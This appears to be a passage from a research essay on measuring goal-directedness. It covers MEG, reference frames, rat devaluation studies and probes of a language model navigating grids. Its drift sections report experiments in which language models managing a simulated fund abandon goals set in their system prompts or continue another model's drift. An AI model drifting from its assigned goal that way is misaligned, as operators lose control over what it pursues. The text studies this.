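Two researchers must make the same choices, including the choice of horizon, before their scores can match. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from such choices that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They support this with a series of cases, mostly against MEG, some much stronger than others.

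### When nothing the mouse does matters

In the simplest case, the grid contains no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good at getting it, and nobody can tell a mouse pursuing cheese from one moving at random. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that the definition is too permissive, because any agent would count as goal-directed towards anything beyond its influence. But MEG gives every mouse in this grid a score of zero. They answer in a footnote that zero is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true only in the sense that none of them is goal-directed at all by this measure.

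A better objection is that the mouse may be searching. Suppose cheese lies to the right in half of all episodes and is absent from the rest, and a mouse that cannot smell it always goes right. Over all episodes, going right is the only optimal policy, so MEG is 0.69. Over the episodes without cheese, MEG is zero, although the mouse behaves the same way. The score depends on which episodes the researcher groups together, and a zero from one episode without cheese doesn't show that the mouse had no goal.

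The next case replaces the mouse with a stone that craves cheese but cannot move. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG may already handle this case, and it does, because a system with one option can score at most ln 1 = 0. The stone scores higher only if the researcher lists an option it doesn't have. If cheese lies on the next square and the listed options are "step" and "stay", the stone counts as always choosing the worse option. Perfect avoidance gets the same MEG score as perfect pursuit, so the stone scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69. But computing MEG requires trying out other policies, which is impossible here because the stone cannot step.

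In the third case, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about zero influence applies, because the mouse's choices lead to different states, even though those states have the same utility. They are right that the theorem as worded doesn't cover this case, since it requires that the decisions affect nothing the utility depends on. But its proof uses only the fact that all policies have the same average utility, which is also true here. MEG towards ending up in the hole is therefore zero, which seems correct. A mouse that always enters from the left could still score 0.69 towards the separate goal of entering from the left.

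Everitt and colleagues' measure handles these problems less well, though Rajcic and Søgaard suggest it might avoid them. The agent's best performance here is no better than random, so the result is 0/0. Lee and McShea's persistence fails in the same way if every possible move leads towards the hole.

### How finely to describe the goal

The objection about adding conditions to a goal is harder to answer. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what happens when a similar condition replaces one on the list. For example, would the mouse be satisfied with cream cheese, or with legal rights to the cheese?

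To see how this affects a score, suppose a mouse chooses among four doors that lead to cheddar, brie, bread and an empty room. A "cheddar mouse" takes the cheddar 80 per cent of the time, and the bread and the empty room 10 per cent each. A "cheese mouse" takes the cheddar half the time and the brie the other half.

| Candidate goal | Cheddar mouse (MEG, nats) | Cheese mouse (MEG, nats) |
|---|---|---|
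| Cheddar | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Any cheese | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Any food | 0.07 | 0.29 |

Which mouse is more goal-directed depends on how the goal is worded. The behaviour provides some guidance, since "cheddar" best predicts the cheddar mouse and "any cheese" best predicts the cheese mouse. But every utility function over a coarse variable, such as whether the mouse got cheese, is also available over a finer one, such as which cheese it got. Refining the target can therefore raise the highest score but never lower it. Choosing whatever predicts best thus favours finer and finer targets, ending with the mouse's own actions, which MacDermott and colleagues warn are an uninformative target.

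We can use description length to decide when to stop adding conditions to a goal, as we did for changes of goal. For the cheddar mouse, "cheddar" saves 0.47 nats per choice compared with "any cheese". If naming one of two cheeses takes ln 2 = 0.69 nats, the narrower goal gives the shorter description after two choices on average. A condition that never affects behaviour saves nothing, so the rule leaves it out. This is a good partial answer, but someone whose language has a short word for cheddar and none for cheese would stop at a different point.

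Sometimes no record of behaviour can show which goal an agent has. If a grid only ever contains one piece of cheese, an agent that wants that piece makes the same moves as one that wants any piece. According to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), behaviour can distinguish two goals only if they produce different policies in some situation the agent can reach. If four equally likely goals produce only two behaviours, with two goals leading to each, even unlimited observation provides at most 0.69 nats of information about the goal, but identifying it would take 1.39.

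An experimenter can learn more about an agent's goal by changing its situation. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of a rat that wants a big yellow cheese and either a small blue one or a small pink one. Spoiling only the blue cheese could show which small cheese the rat wants. According to Arghal and colleagues, such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent is optimal and generalises perfectly. Those assumptions exclude imperfect agents, for which measuring goal-directedness by degree is most useful.

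The objection therefore weakens claims about which goal a system has more than claims about how strongly it pursues a stated goal. If the goals "this piece" and "any piece" give every policy the same utility in the grid, they also give the same MEG, so the researcher doesn't need to choose between them.

The list of candidate goals can distort results too. If it contains ten kinds of cheese and one kind of bread, all with equal weight, cheese starts out ten times as likely as bread. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) addresses a similar distortion by making every state of the world model a possible goal. This removes the hand-written list, but someone still has to decide how finely to divide the world into states.

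### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard next put two mice in a grid with cheese at one end. Each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and they move simultaneously. Each decision now depends on the other, so the causal graph contains a loop and the usual method of computing probabilities fails. If the mice compete, one that sees its rival walk away from the cheese must work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Researchers can solve such problems as games, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Alternatively, they can model what one mouse believes about the other, including what the other believes about the first, and so on.

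The loop comes partly from how the mice's interaction is described. If the mice move at the same time, neither can see the other's current move. If each reacts to the other's previous move, a graph with separate variables for each moment has no loop. Each mouse's best policy still depends on the other's policy, but a researcher can score one mouse by treating the other as part of the environment, using the policy it actually follows.

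For example, suppose there is cheese on both sides, and a larger mouse always goes left and takes the cheese there. The smaller mouse goes right nine times in ten. If the researcher includes the larger mouse in the environment, the smaller one's MEG towards getting cheese is 0.37. If the researcher leaves it out, both directions lead to cheese in the model, and MEG is zero. This supports Rajcic and Søgaard's warning about single-agent models, but it also shows that such a model can be repaired by including the other agent in the environment. The repair works less well if the larger mouse learns from the smaller one, because the larger mouse's policy then won't stay fixed while the researcher works out what the smaller mouse could have achieved with other policies.

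A quantity can be hard to compute without depending on the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something is not evidence of its absence. They would prefer to study goal-directed behaviour by simulating many interacting agents, but they can accept measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings.

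### Four conditions and a reference frame

Abel and colleagues make a more general argument that doesn't rely on problem cases for one measure. They adopt a definition of agency with four conditions. The system must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adaptively select its outputs in light of that goal. They argue that nobody can check any of these conditions without first making a commitment that the system itself does not determine. A reference frame is the set of all four commitments. Here are two possible frames for a thermostat:

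| Condition | One frame | Another frame |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Sensor and switch | Switch only |
| Source of action | Variables for the switch and the room | A further variable for the designer's blueprint |
| Goal | Any goal that predicts the switching | Only a goal that predicts it better than a direct rule |
| Adaptive selection | Any change in output counts | Only a change of rule counts |

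The thermostat is an agent in the first frame. In the second it is not, because it never changes its rule.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the choice of boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. This choice can change a score. Suppose a mouse's brain always sends its legs towards the cheese, but the legs stumble the wrong way one time in five. MEG is 0.69 if the boundary is around the brain, where the decision is the command, but 0.19 if it is around the whole body, where the decision is the movement.

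But not every change of boundary matters. Abel and colleagues also mention a learning program whose boundary may or may not include its random number generator. Suppose a mouse uses such a generator to go to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. If the generator is outside the boundary, the mouse follows a fixed rule based on a number it observes. MEG towards the cheese is still 0.19, because the number is unrelated to where the cheese is and the model mouse ignores the number.

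They illustrate the source of action by contrasting a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. They rely on Kenton and colleagues' result that the choice of variables determines where the algorithm finds agents. One of Kenton and colleagues' examples is a learning system with an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which predicts their rewards. The algorithm finds two agents when the graph includes all the variables and one when the graph is coarser. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate.

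The condition about goals has the most formal support. Abel and colleagues say that any system can be described as if it had a goal, even if a rock's goal is just to convince all observers that it is a rock. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves a version of this. In its framework, every system is optimal for some combination of goal and beliefs, though possibly a trivial one, and usually for many. The framework assumes that the observer already knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, so more data would not rule out any of these combinations.

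These arguments show that two frames can give different answers about the same system, but not that all frames are equally good. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary and leave open how to make it. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, with a formal definition and proof still to come. A related formal paper, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), defines agents relative to an interface, which consists of a set of actions and a set of observations. Swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent, so at this level the mathematics doesn't determine whether the mouse or the grid is the agent.

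### Velocity also depends on a frame

The obvious reply is that velocity also depends on a reference frame, and people measure it every day. Relative to the ground, a passenger sitting in a train at 100 km/h is faster than someone strolling along the platform. Relative to the train, the passenger is at rest and the stroller is faster. The ranking reverses, as it did for the cheddar mouse and the cheese mouse, but that doesn't make speed a matter of opinion. *Wigner's Frame* (2025), a paper on quantum mechanics, similarly argues that states can be relative to a reference frame without being subjective, since all observers in that frame have access to the same facts.

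This reply shows that a relative score can still be objective. A goal-directedness score may describe a relation, as Rajcic and Søgaard say, but so does a velocity. Two researchers who agree on the policy, environment, options, utility function and baseline will compute the same MEG.

The comparison with velocity is also weak because physicists can convert a velocity from one frame to another by a known rule, while no rule converts a mouse's score towards cheddar into its score towards cheese. A researcher has to recalculate the score from the behaviour. At most there are partial rules, such as that a finer target never has a lower maximum score.

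A researcher can therefore publish the frame along with the number, as in "0.19 nats towards getting the cheese, compared with random choice between two directions, for the whole mouse". *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) does this for its measures of agency, stating which features of the system it tracks and over what time horizons, and comparing systems only when these choices match. This is enough for comparing two mice in one grid, but it is much harder to find a frame that suits both a bacterium and a language model.

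### What would make one frame better

Abel and colleagues suggest that frames could be chosen for their predictive or explanatory power. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but only the centre of gravity is useful in a scientific theory. A goal-directedness score could likewise be exact but useless. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister similarly holds that a pattern is an objective feature of the data but becomes significant only when an observer picks it out.

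Some requirements for choosing variables apply before anyone makes a prediction. Kenton and colleagues recommend variables that researchers know how to measure and change, and whose values cover every possibility without overlapping. Setting one variable should also never rule out a value of another by definition. For example, "gets cheese" and "gets cheddar" shouldn't be in the same graph, because not getting cheese rules out getting cheddar.

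To prevent people from choosing a frame that gives the answer they want, researchers could fix the allowed descriptions and a criterion in advance, then select the best description. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) analyses this procedure for a related problem, deciding when a coarser description of a system reveals something new. It finds that a shared criterion somewhat reduces dependence on the observer. The result still depends on the criterion and the allowed descriptions, and several descriptions may tie for best.

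Other researchers look for a standard in the system itself. *A Matter of Time* proposes one for living things, the organism's own continued viability, but a thermostat has no such stake in staying intact. Francis Heylighen's broader proposal, discussed in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), treats a system as goal-directed to the extent that it stays, despite disturbances, within the region of states from which it returns to the same end state. A ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl meets this definition, so Heylighen also requires the system to be far from equilibrium. This requirement excludes the patterns in Lenia, an artificial-life simulation without an explicit energy variable, even though they meet many of the usual criteria. Whether the shape of the region of return could be the basis for a general measure is an open question, and researchers would also have to decide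 which disturbances to count.

### The length of a step

A step-by-step measure seems to add another arbitrary choice, the length of a step. A step could be a stride or a second for a mouse, and a word, a move or a whole turn of conversation for a language model. The choice can affect the score. Suppose a mouse picks a direction once every two strides and heads for the cheese three times out of four. Scoring each stride as a separate decision gives 0.26 nats per pair of strides, whereas scoring the pair as one decision gives 0.13.

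But whole-episode measures require the same choice. MEG would also count this mouse's choices twice, and Orseau and colleagues assume discrete time steps. Averaging over the episode makes the choice less visible but doesn't remove it. A step-by-step measure does require the researcher to choose a horizon as well, and a window width if they use a window.

An experiment can also help find the right step length. If the researcher moves the cheese at different moments and the mouse only changes course at every second stride, each of its decisions covers two strides. No comparable experiment determines the horizon, because the same mouse may be correcting its balance over half a second and searching for food over ten minutes.

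## Does goal-directedness vary within an episode?

Performance often varies within an episode, but a drop can have several causes. The later steps may be harder, or the agent may have lost information it needs. It may have switched to another goal that it pursues just as strongly, or it may be pursuing the same goal less strongly. Only weaker pursuit makes the agent less goal-directed overall. A change of goal lowers its score towards one goal but raises its score towards another.

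### Rats and spoiled food

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem, because they need to tell goal-directed action from habit. Their main test is outcome devaluation. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes its usual form. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine, the compartment where a pellet arrives. The experimenter then makes the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with illness. The rats get the lever back, but no pellets arrive, so they can't learn anything new about them. A rat that presses less than before was pressing for the pellets, while one that keeps pressing as before is acting out of habit. *Hierarchical Action Control* gives a stricter definition, under which a goal-directed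 action must also change when it no longer causes the outcome.

Moderately trained rats press a lever less after the food it delivers is devalued. Heavily trained rats keep pressing, but they enter the food magazine less often. A habit and a goal-directed action can therefore follow each other within one short episode. The evidence is thin, however. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, the effect on magazine entry was statistically significant only when the experimenters pooled normal rats with rats that had brain lesions, and few other researchers have tested magazine entry in heavily trained rats.

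Daw and colleagues explain the pattern with two ways of valuing an action. Tree search looks ahead, from the lever to the pellet to what the pellet is now worth. Caching stores one number for each action, based on past rewards. A cached value is quick to use, but it doesn't change when someone spoils the food. In their model, the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. Early in training that is tree search, because it makes better use of limited experience. But each step of looking ahead adds some error. After long training, caching therefore controls the lever press, which is further from the food, while tree search still controls the magazine entry.

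On this account, the rat becomes more goal-directed as it gets closer to the food because it has less left to work out. Difficulty is then a cause of the change in goal-directedness, not just a rival explanation for it. Lesion studies support the idea of two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum still respond to devaluation after heavy training, whereas damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it.

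### Tracking people from trial to trial

Experimenters usually devalue a rat's food once, but Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, studied a task in which the valuable outcome kept changing. According to Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator*, people in a brain scanner chose left or right twice to move through on-screen rooms, then collected the coins in the last room. Before each round, they learned which colour of coin they could exchange for money, so each round worked like a small devaluation test. In some rounds every colour paid, so habit was good enough. The experimenters also varied how likely each choice was to lead to a given room.

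The computer model that best matched the choices and brain scans contained a habitual system, a goal-directed system and an "arbitrator". The arbitrator compared each system's predictions with what happened and gave more control to the more reliable one. The share of goal-directed control therefore rose and fell during the session.

This is better evidence of change over time than a single devaluation test, but the shares are estimates from a model that assumes two systems. The participants also presumably wanted money throughout, even though how they chose changed, and relying on habit can be sensible when predictions are unreliable. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) found that task complexity also affects how the two systems share control.

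### Problems with the two-way split

Later work has made the division between habit and goal-directed action less clear. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, found that both habit-like and goal-directed learning influenced people's choices. A brain signal that researchers had linked to habit-like learning also reflected both, in about the same proportions as the choices. *Bad habits–good goals?* accordingly places each response on a continuum between the two.

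Passing a devaluation test doesn't prove that an animal plans ahead. *Reward Bases* describes a learner that stores separate values for different types of reward. Such a learner can store one value for the food a lever brings and another for the water, then ignore the food value when it is full. Its behaviour changes immediately, although it never works out what the lever will do.

Failing the test doesn't prove that an action is a habit either. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had trained for three days kept pressing a key for food they had just eaten their fill of, whereas those who had trained for one day pressed less. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people through extra training, two of them with Tricomi's task. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026)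 suggest that some people in these experiments still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They replaced food with money, so that pressing for the devalued outcome meant a loss. Among 107 students, the amount of training made no difference, and most responded in a goal-directed way. Apparent habits were more common among those who had misunderstood the instructions. People who seemed less goal-directed were therefore often pursuing a goal that the experimenters thought they had removed, or lacked information about the task.

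Some experiments test whether goal-directedness changes within a single decision. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes one in which Hardwick and colleagues had people practise matching four symbols to four keys over 4,000 trials, then swapped two of the keys. When people had to answer quickly, they often pressed the old key. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, they did no worse than people who had practised for only about 40 trials. This suggests that goal-directed control needs time to override a habit.

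But the pattern depends on the test. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* compared a key-swapping task with a devaluation task. As people took longer to prepare, habitual responses became less common in the first task and more common in the second, at least before the researchers adjusted for how readily people responded in general. Measuring both kinds of control directly is one way around this problem. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (Wagner, Frölich and colleagues, 2026) did this with 60 people, using a task in which the goal sometimes agreed with a trained sequence of actions and sometimes conflicted with it.

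### A language model crossing a grid

Arghal and colleagues tested the open model gpt-oss-20b on square grids 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide. They used six densities of walls, from an open floor to a maze, and made ten grids for each combination of size and density. The model attempted each grid ten times, making 3,000 runs in total. A run ended when the model reached the goal or had taken one and a half times as many steps as the shortest route.

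Arghal and colleagues showed the model the whole grid at every step. They had also tried hiding the squares it hadn't yet come near. In that version, even the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced its steps and moved towards known dead ends, and its reasoning focused on the current position and left out past moves. Showing the whole grid removed the need to remember and explore, which made the remaining errors easier to interpret.

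The share of optimal moves fell steadily with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps away. This is weak evidence that the strength of pursuit changed, though a graph of accuracy over time could make the model look increasingly goal-directed, because a successful run starts far from the goal and ends beside it. Squares far from the goal occur mostly in large grids, which are harder anyway. When Arghal and colleagues compared grids of similar size and density, distance made much difference only in the larger ones, and even there a longer route requires more planning. Reflecting or rotating the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring particular layouts.

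When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded in all 100 runs. With the door removed, it still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs. About 97 per cent of all its moves were optimal, but 75 per cent of the rest went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It may have briefly pursued the key for its own sake, or it may have pursued the original goal throughout and wrongly treated the key as necessary for reaching it.

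In another test, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs with the key present and 76 per cent without it. Arghal and colleagues attribute the difference to the distraction, but with about 100 runs of each kind, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Reading the model's map

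Arghal and colleagues tested whether wrong moves came from wrong information. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that decode facts from a model's internal activity. One probe labelled each square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. It was right about 75 per cent of the time before the model reasoned about its move and 60 per cent afterwards. Before the model reasoned, the probe placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, even on the largest grids.

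Arghal and colleagues used a different probe to decode the model's next ten moves. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe was more accurate before reasoning, but even then it got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a broad picture of the grid towards choosing the next move. The model may still have the broader information, because the probes use the activity at only three positions in the text and the model can still access the grid in its prompt.

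They then worked out the best moves on the map decoded from the model's activity before reasoning, and compared them with the moves the model made.

| Grids | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 squares a side | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 15 squares a side | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Few walls (density 0.2) | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
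| Mazes (density 1.0) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |
| Average over grid sizes | 86.9% | 82.5% | 57.9% |

On average, more than half of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map were accurate. If that map reflects what the model believed, many of its failures were due to poor information rather than weak pursuit of the goal. But a wrong move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by chance. The true grid also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did, which is surprising if the map reflects the model's beliefs.

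Arghal and colleagues blame the way they turned a blurred location into a single square. When they allowed several possible squares for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. Some of that improvement is automatic, because allowing more squares makes more moves count as optimal. Editing the model's internal activity changed its moves only when they edited every layer at once, so they have not shown that the model uses the map the probe decodes.

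### Drift from an assigned goal

Goal drift is movement away from an assigned goal during an episode. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four language models from 2024 as managers of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a run) set the model's goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock suited one goal and conflicted with the other. The model then received news articles and emails that encouraged it to pursue the competing goal but did not order it to change.

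Drift through actions is the share of the budget that went into the right stocks in an undisturbed run, minus the same share in the test run. If the shares are 80 and 60 per cent, drift is 0.2. After 30 simulated quarters, drift was between 0.51 and 0.93 for models told to maximise profits and between 0.25 and 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Every model drifted much less when the prompt added that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal".

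A drift score measures how far a model's behaviour departs from its assigned goal, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean low goal-directedness. Suppose a model told to maximise profits chooses low-emission stocks 93 per cent of the time. Its MEG is 0.44 nats, because the goal of low emissions predicts its choices well. A model that chooses those stocks at random half the time has a MEG of zero but a lower drift score.

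In a harder version, the model first had to pursue profits as a means of reducing emissions, then recognise when to switch back and sell its high-emission stocks. Longer first phases produced more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, and it left only a few stocks unsold even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). In general, models drifted more by failing to sell high-emission stocks than by buying new ones.

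Arike and colleagues also tested some of the possible causes. To see whether models drifted because the original instructions were too far back, they replaced the first phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token. Most models then drifted much less, so distance alone doesn't explain the drift. They also kept the user's messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of such replies, which suggests that models copy patterns from their own earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence suggestive. If the conclusion is right, the process resembles habit, because repetition makes an action more likely whatever its outcome.

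When asked for its goal at the end of the run that combined a temporary goal with outside pressure, GPT-4o mini usually named one that conflicted with its instructions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. This is consistent with GPT-4o mini having changed its goal, but a model may also infer its goal from the record of what it has just done.

### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Arike and colleagues had added up investments over the whole test period, so early mistakes kept counting against a model that later recovered. Menon and colleagues gave each quarter its own score:

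GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right stocks − wrong stocks) / total budget

A model that puts everything into the wrong stocks for five quarters, then moves everything into the right ones for five, goes from 1 to 0 on the new score. With equal budgets and a perfect baseline, the earlier measure would give 0.5 for the ten quarters overall. But the new score doesn't distinguish a model that splits its money evenly, and so serves both goals, from one that invests nothing and serves neither, since both get 0.5.

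Under pressure alone, all the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters. Menon and colleagues then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. The same model can therefore act differently depending on the history it is given. But the models also inherited a portfolio full of the wrong stocks, which made the task harder than starting from scratch.

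The results come closest to showing weaker pursuit when GPT-4o mini had already gone through a 32-quarter first phase and a change of goal. Most of the newer models then identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the old stocks. They had neither forgotten the goal nor openly replaced it, but they may have misunderstood what it required. In a related test, GPT-5-mini fell short under a vaguer prompt but succeeded consistently once the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. The clearer prompt helped most other models little or not at all, so ambiguity explains only part of the drift.

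Another test gives better evidence about changes of goal. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profits for 15 quarters, then edited the original system prompt to demand low emissions and let them continue. GPT and Gemini models switched, while Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profits. In nearly every run, the model followed one goal or the other perfectly. The models that didn't switch failed the new assignment but were as goal-directed as before.

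Menon and colleagues also had models order patients in an emergency room by whether they were insured, while messages urged them to go by medical need. They measured drift as the share of possible ordering mistakes that the model made. In this setting, most models recovered much better after taking over from GPT-4o mini. A score near the middle is again ambiguous. If insurance and medical need are unrelated, a model will score about 0.5 whether it orders patients entirely by need or at random.

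### Does drift level off?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing indefinitely. At each turn, they compared a smaller model's next-token probabilities with GPT-4.1's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match. In one task, models repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational tone and personal anecdotes. In another, models played airline or shop customers with a fixed goal.

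Divergence stayed within a limited range in both tasks. Reminders of the goal lowered average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent in the customer task, and the average rating from a language-model judge rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

To test whether something pulls divergence back towards a stable level, Dongre and colleagues fitted this equation to the rewriting task, where D is the divergence at a given turn:

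change in D by the next turn = a + b × D

They interpret a negative b as a restoring force. But b is also negative when divergence fluctuates at random around an average, because an unusually high value is likely to be followed by a lower one. If the fluctuations are independent from turn to turn, b is −1. The estimate for Llama 3.1 70B was −1.05, so its divergence at one turn was almost no help in predicting its divergence at the next. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b was −2.44. Under the equation, each departure from the stable level would then be followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction, so divergence would swing ever more widely. The rewriting task had only eight turns, so each run provides only seven changes to fit.

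In these data, divergence didn't grow steadily over a short conversation, but that doesn't show what happens in long runs. Arike and colleagues found that drift increased as the first phase grew from a few quarters to 64. Comparing a model with GPT-4.1 also confuses goal with style, since a differently worded reply can serve the same goal equally well.

The benefit of reminders has more than one possible explanation too. A reminder might restore information that the model had stopped using, or make the model give the goal more weight. The stronger prompts in the investment experiments could also work in either way.

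### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different, and an experimenter can test for it:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Harder steps | A fresh copy of the agent does equally badly from the same situation | Start a new run from a late step |
| Lost information | Errors fit the agent's mistaken beliefs, and restating the facts helps | Restate the facts without mentioning the goal |
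| Changed goal | Another goal predicts the later actions well | Score the actions against several goals |
| Weaker pursuit | No candidate goal predicts the later actions well, even on easy steps with the facts restated | Combine the other tests |

Arghal and colleagues address difficulty and information, and Menon and colleagues isolate changes of goal by editing the prompt. Okcu and colleagues divide regret to separate poor information from poor use of it, but they compared the model before and after reasoning, not early and late in an episode. None of these experiments combines all the tests. So far, they provide much better evidence that a model's performance and the goal it pursues can change than that the strength with which it pursues any goal can change.

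With a few changes, the investment experiment could test for weaker pursuit. Suppose a model chooses the right stocks 60 per cent of the time late in a run. A fresh copy with the same portfolio scores 95 per cent, so difficulty explains little of the shortfall. Restating the facts raises the original model's score to 75 per cent, still 20 points below the fresh copy's. With only two types of stock, every wrong purchase appears to serve the competing goal. If the experimenter adds stocks with low profits and high emissions, a model that has changed its goal should still avoid them, while one that no longer pursues either goal should start to buy them.

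## Is coherence the same thing as goal-directedness?

A system that pursues a single goal shouldn't work against itself, so researchers often look for goals by testing for coherence. But they use the word in different ways. Coherence between choices means preferences fit together, so a person who picks tea over coffee and coffee over juice also picks tea over juice. Coherence between runs means doing the same thing on every attempt at a task. Coherence along a run means the late steps of a single attempt serve the same end as the early ones. Only the last kind is directly about change within a run, but the best-known measures compare choices or repeated runs.

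### Choices that conflict

Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to swap a drink for one they prefer. A trader can swap their juice for coffee, the coffee for tea and the tea for juice. The person then has juice again but is three pence poorer, and the trader can repeat the swaps. Economists call this a money pump, and some writers use it to argue that advanced AI systems would have coherent goals.

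Economists look for the same kind of conflict in ordinary purchases. A buyer has 10 to spend on apples and pears on two occasions, and the prices change in between:

| Price of an apple, a pear | Apples and pears bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 4, 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 10 | 8 |

On each occasion the buyer could have bought the other bundle and had 2 left to spend on more fruit. So the first purchase suggests a preference for four apples and two pears, and the second suggests the opposite. No utility function that always favours more fruit fits both purchases. More generally, Afriat's theorem shows that some well-behaved utility function fits a set of purchases if and only if they contain no such cycle. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a 2024 survey of the field, describes the absence of cycles as the essence of utility maximisation.

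Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious a conflict is. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) sets out a version in which a purchase counts as evidence against another bundle only if that bundle cost no more than a fraction e of what the buyer spent. The index is the highest e at which the conflict disappears. Here the buyer spent 10 each time, and the rejected bundle cost 8. At e = 0.8, each purchase shows only that the buyer liked the chosen bundle at least as much as the other. Both purchases then fit a buyer who liked the bundles equally, so the index is 0.8.

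A trader could also exploit this buyer by getting each bundle for 8 when it is cheap and selling it to the buyer for 10 when it is expensive. The trader would make a profit of 4 on sales of 20. The money pump index expresses this profit as a share of the buyer's spending, which here is 0.2. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) lists this index as one of several alternatives.

A high index can be misleading. If the second purchase had been three apples and four pears for 11, that bundle would have cost exactly 10 on the first occasion. The choices would still conflict, but any e below 1 would remove the conflict, so the index would be 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) warns about such ties. A more common problem is having too few observed choices. The two purchases in the table can conflict only if the buyer takes more than three and a third apples on the first occasion and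 more than three and a third pears on the second. Someone who spent 10 at random each time would meet each condition a third of the time, and so would pass the test eight times in nine. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* used 25 decisions for each score.

Even a perfect coherence score over many choices doesn't show that a system has a goal. A balance scale always tips towards the heavier object, so its "choices" contain no cycles and fit a utility function equal to weight, but the scale isn't trying to achieve anything. Conversely, a mouse that prefers cheddar to brie, brie to gouda and gouda to cheddar has incoherent preferences, yet it may run straight to whichever cheese it picks and get round every obstacle.

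The index also doesn't depend on the order of the choices. A buyer who was muddled about fruit and one who firmly wanted apples in the morning and pears in the afternoon can both score 0.8. Scoring the morning and afternoon separately would tell them apart, but only if each period had many purchases, because a single purchase can't conflict with itself and always scores 1.

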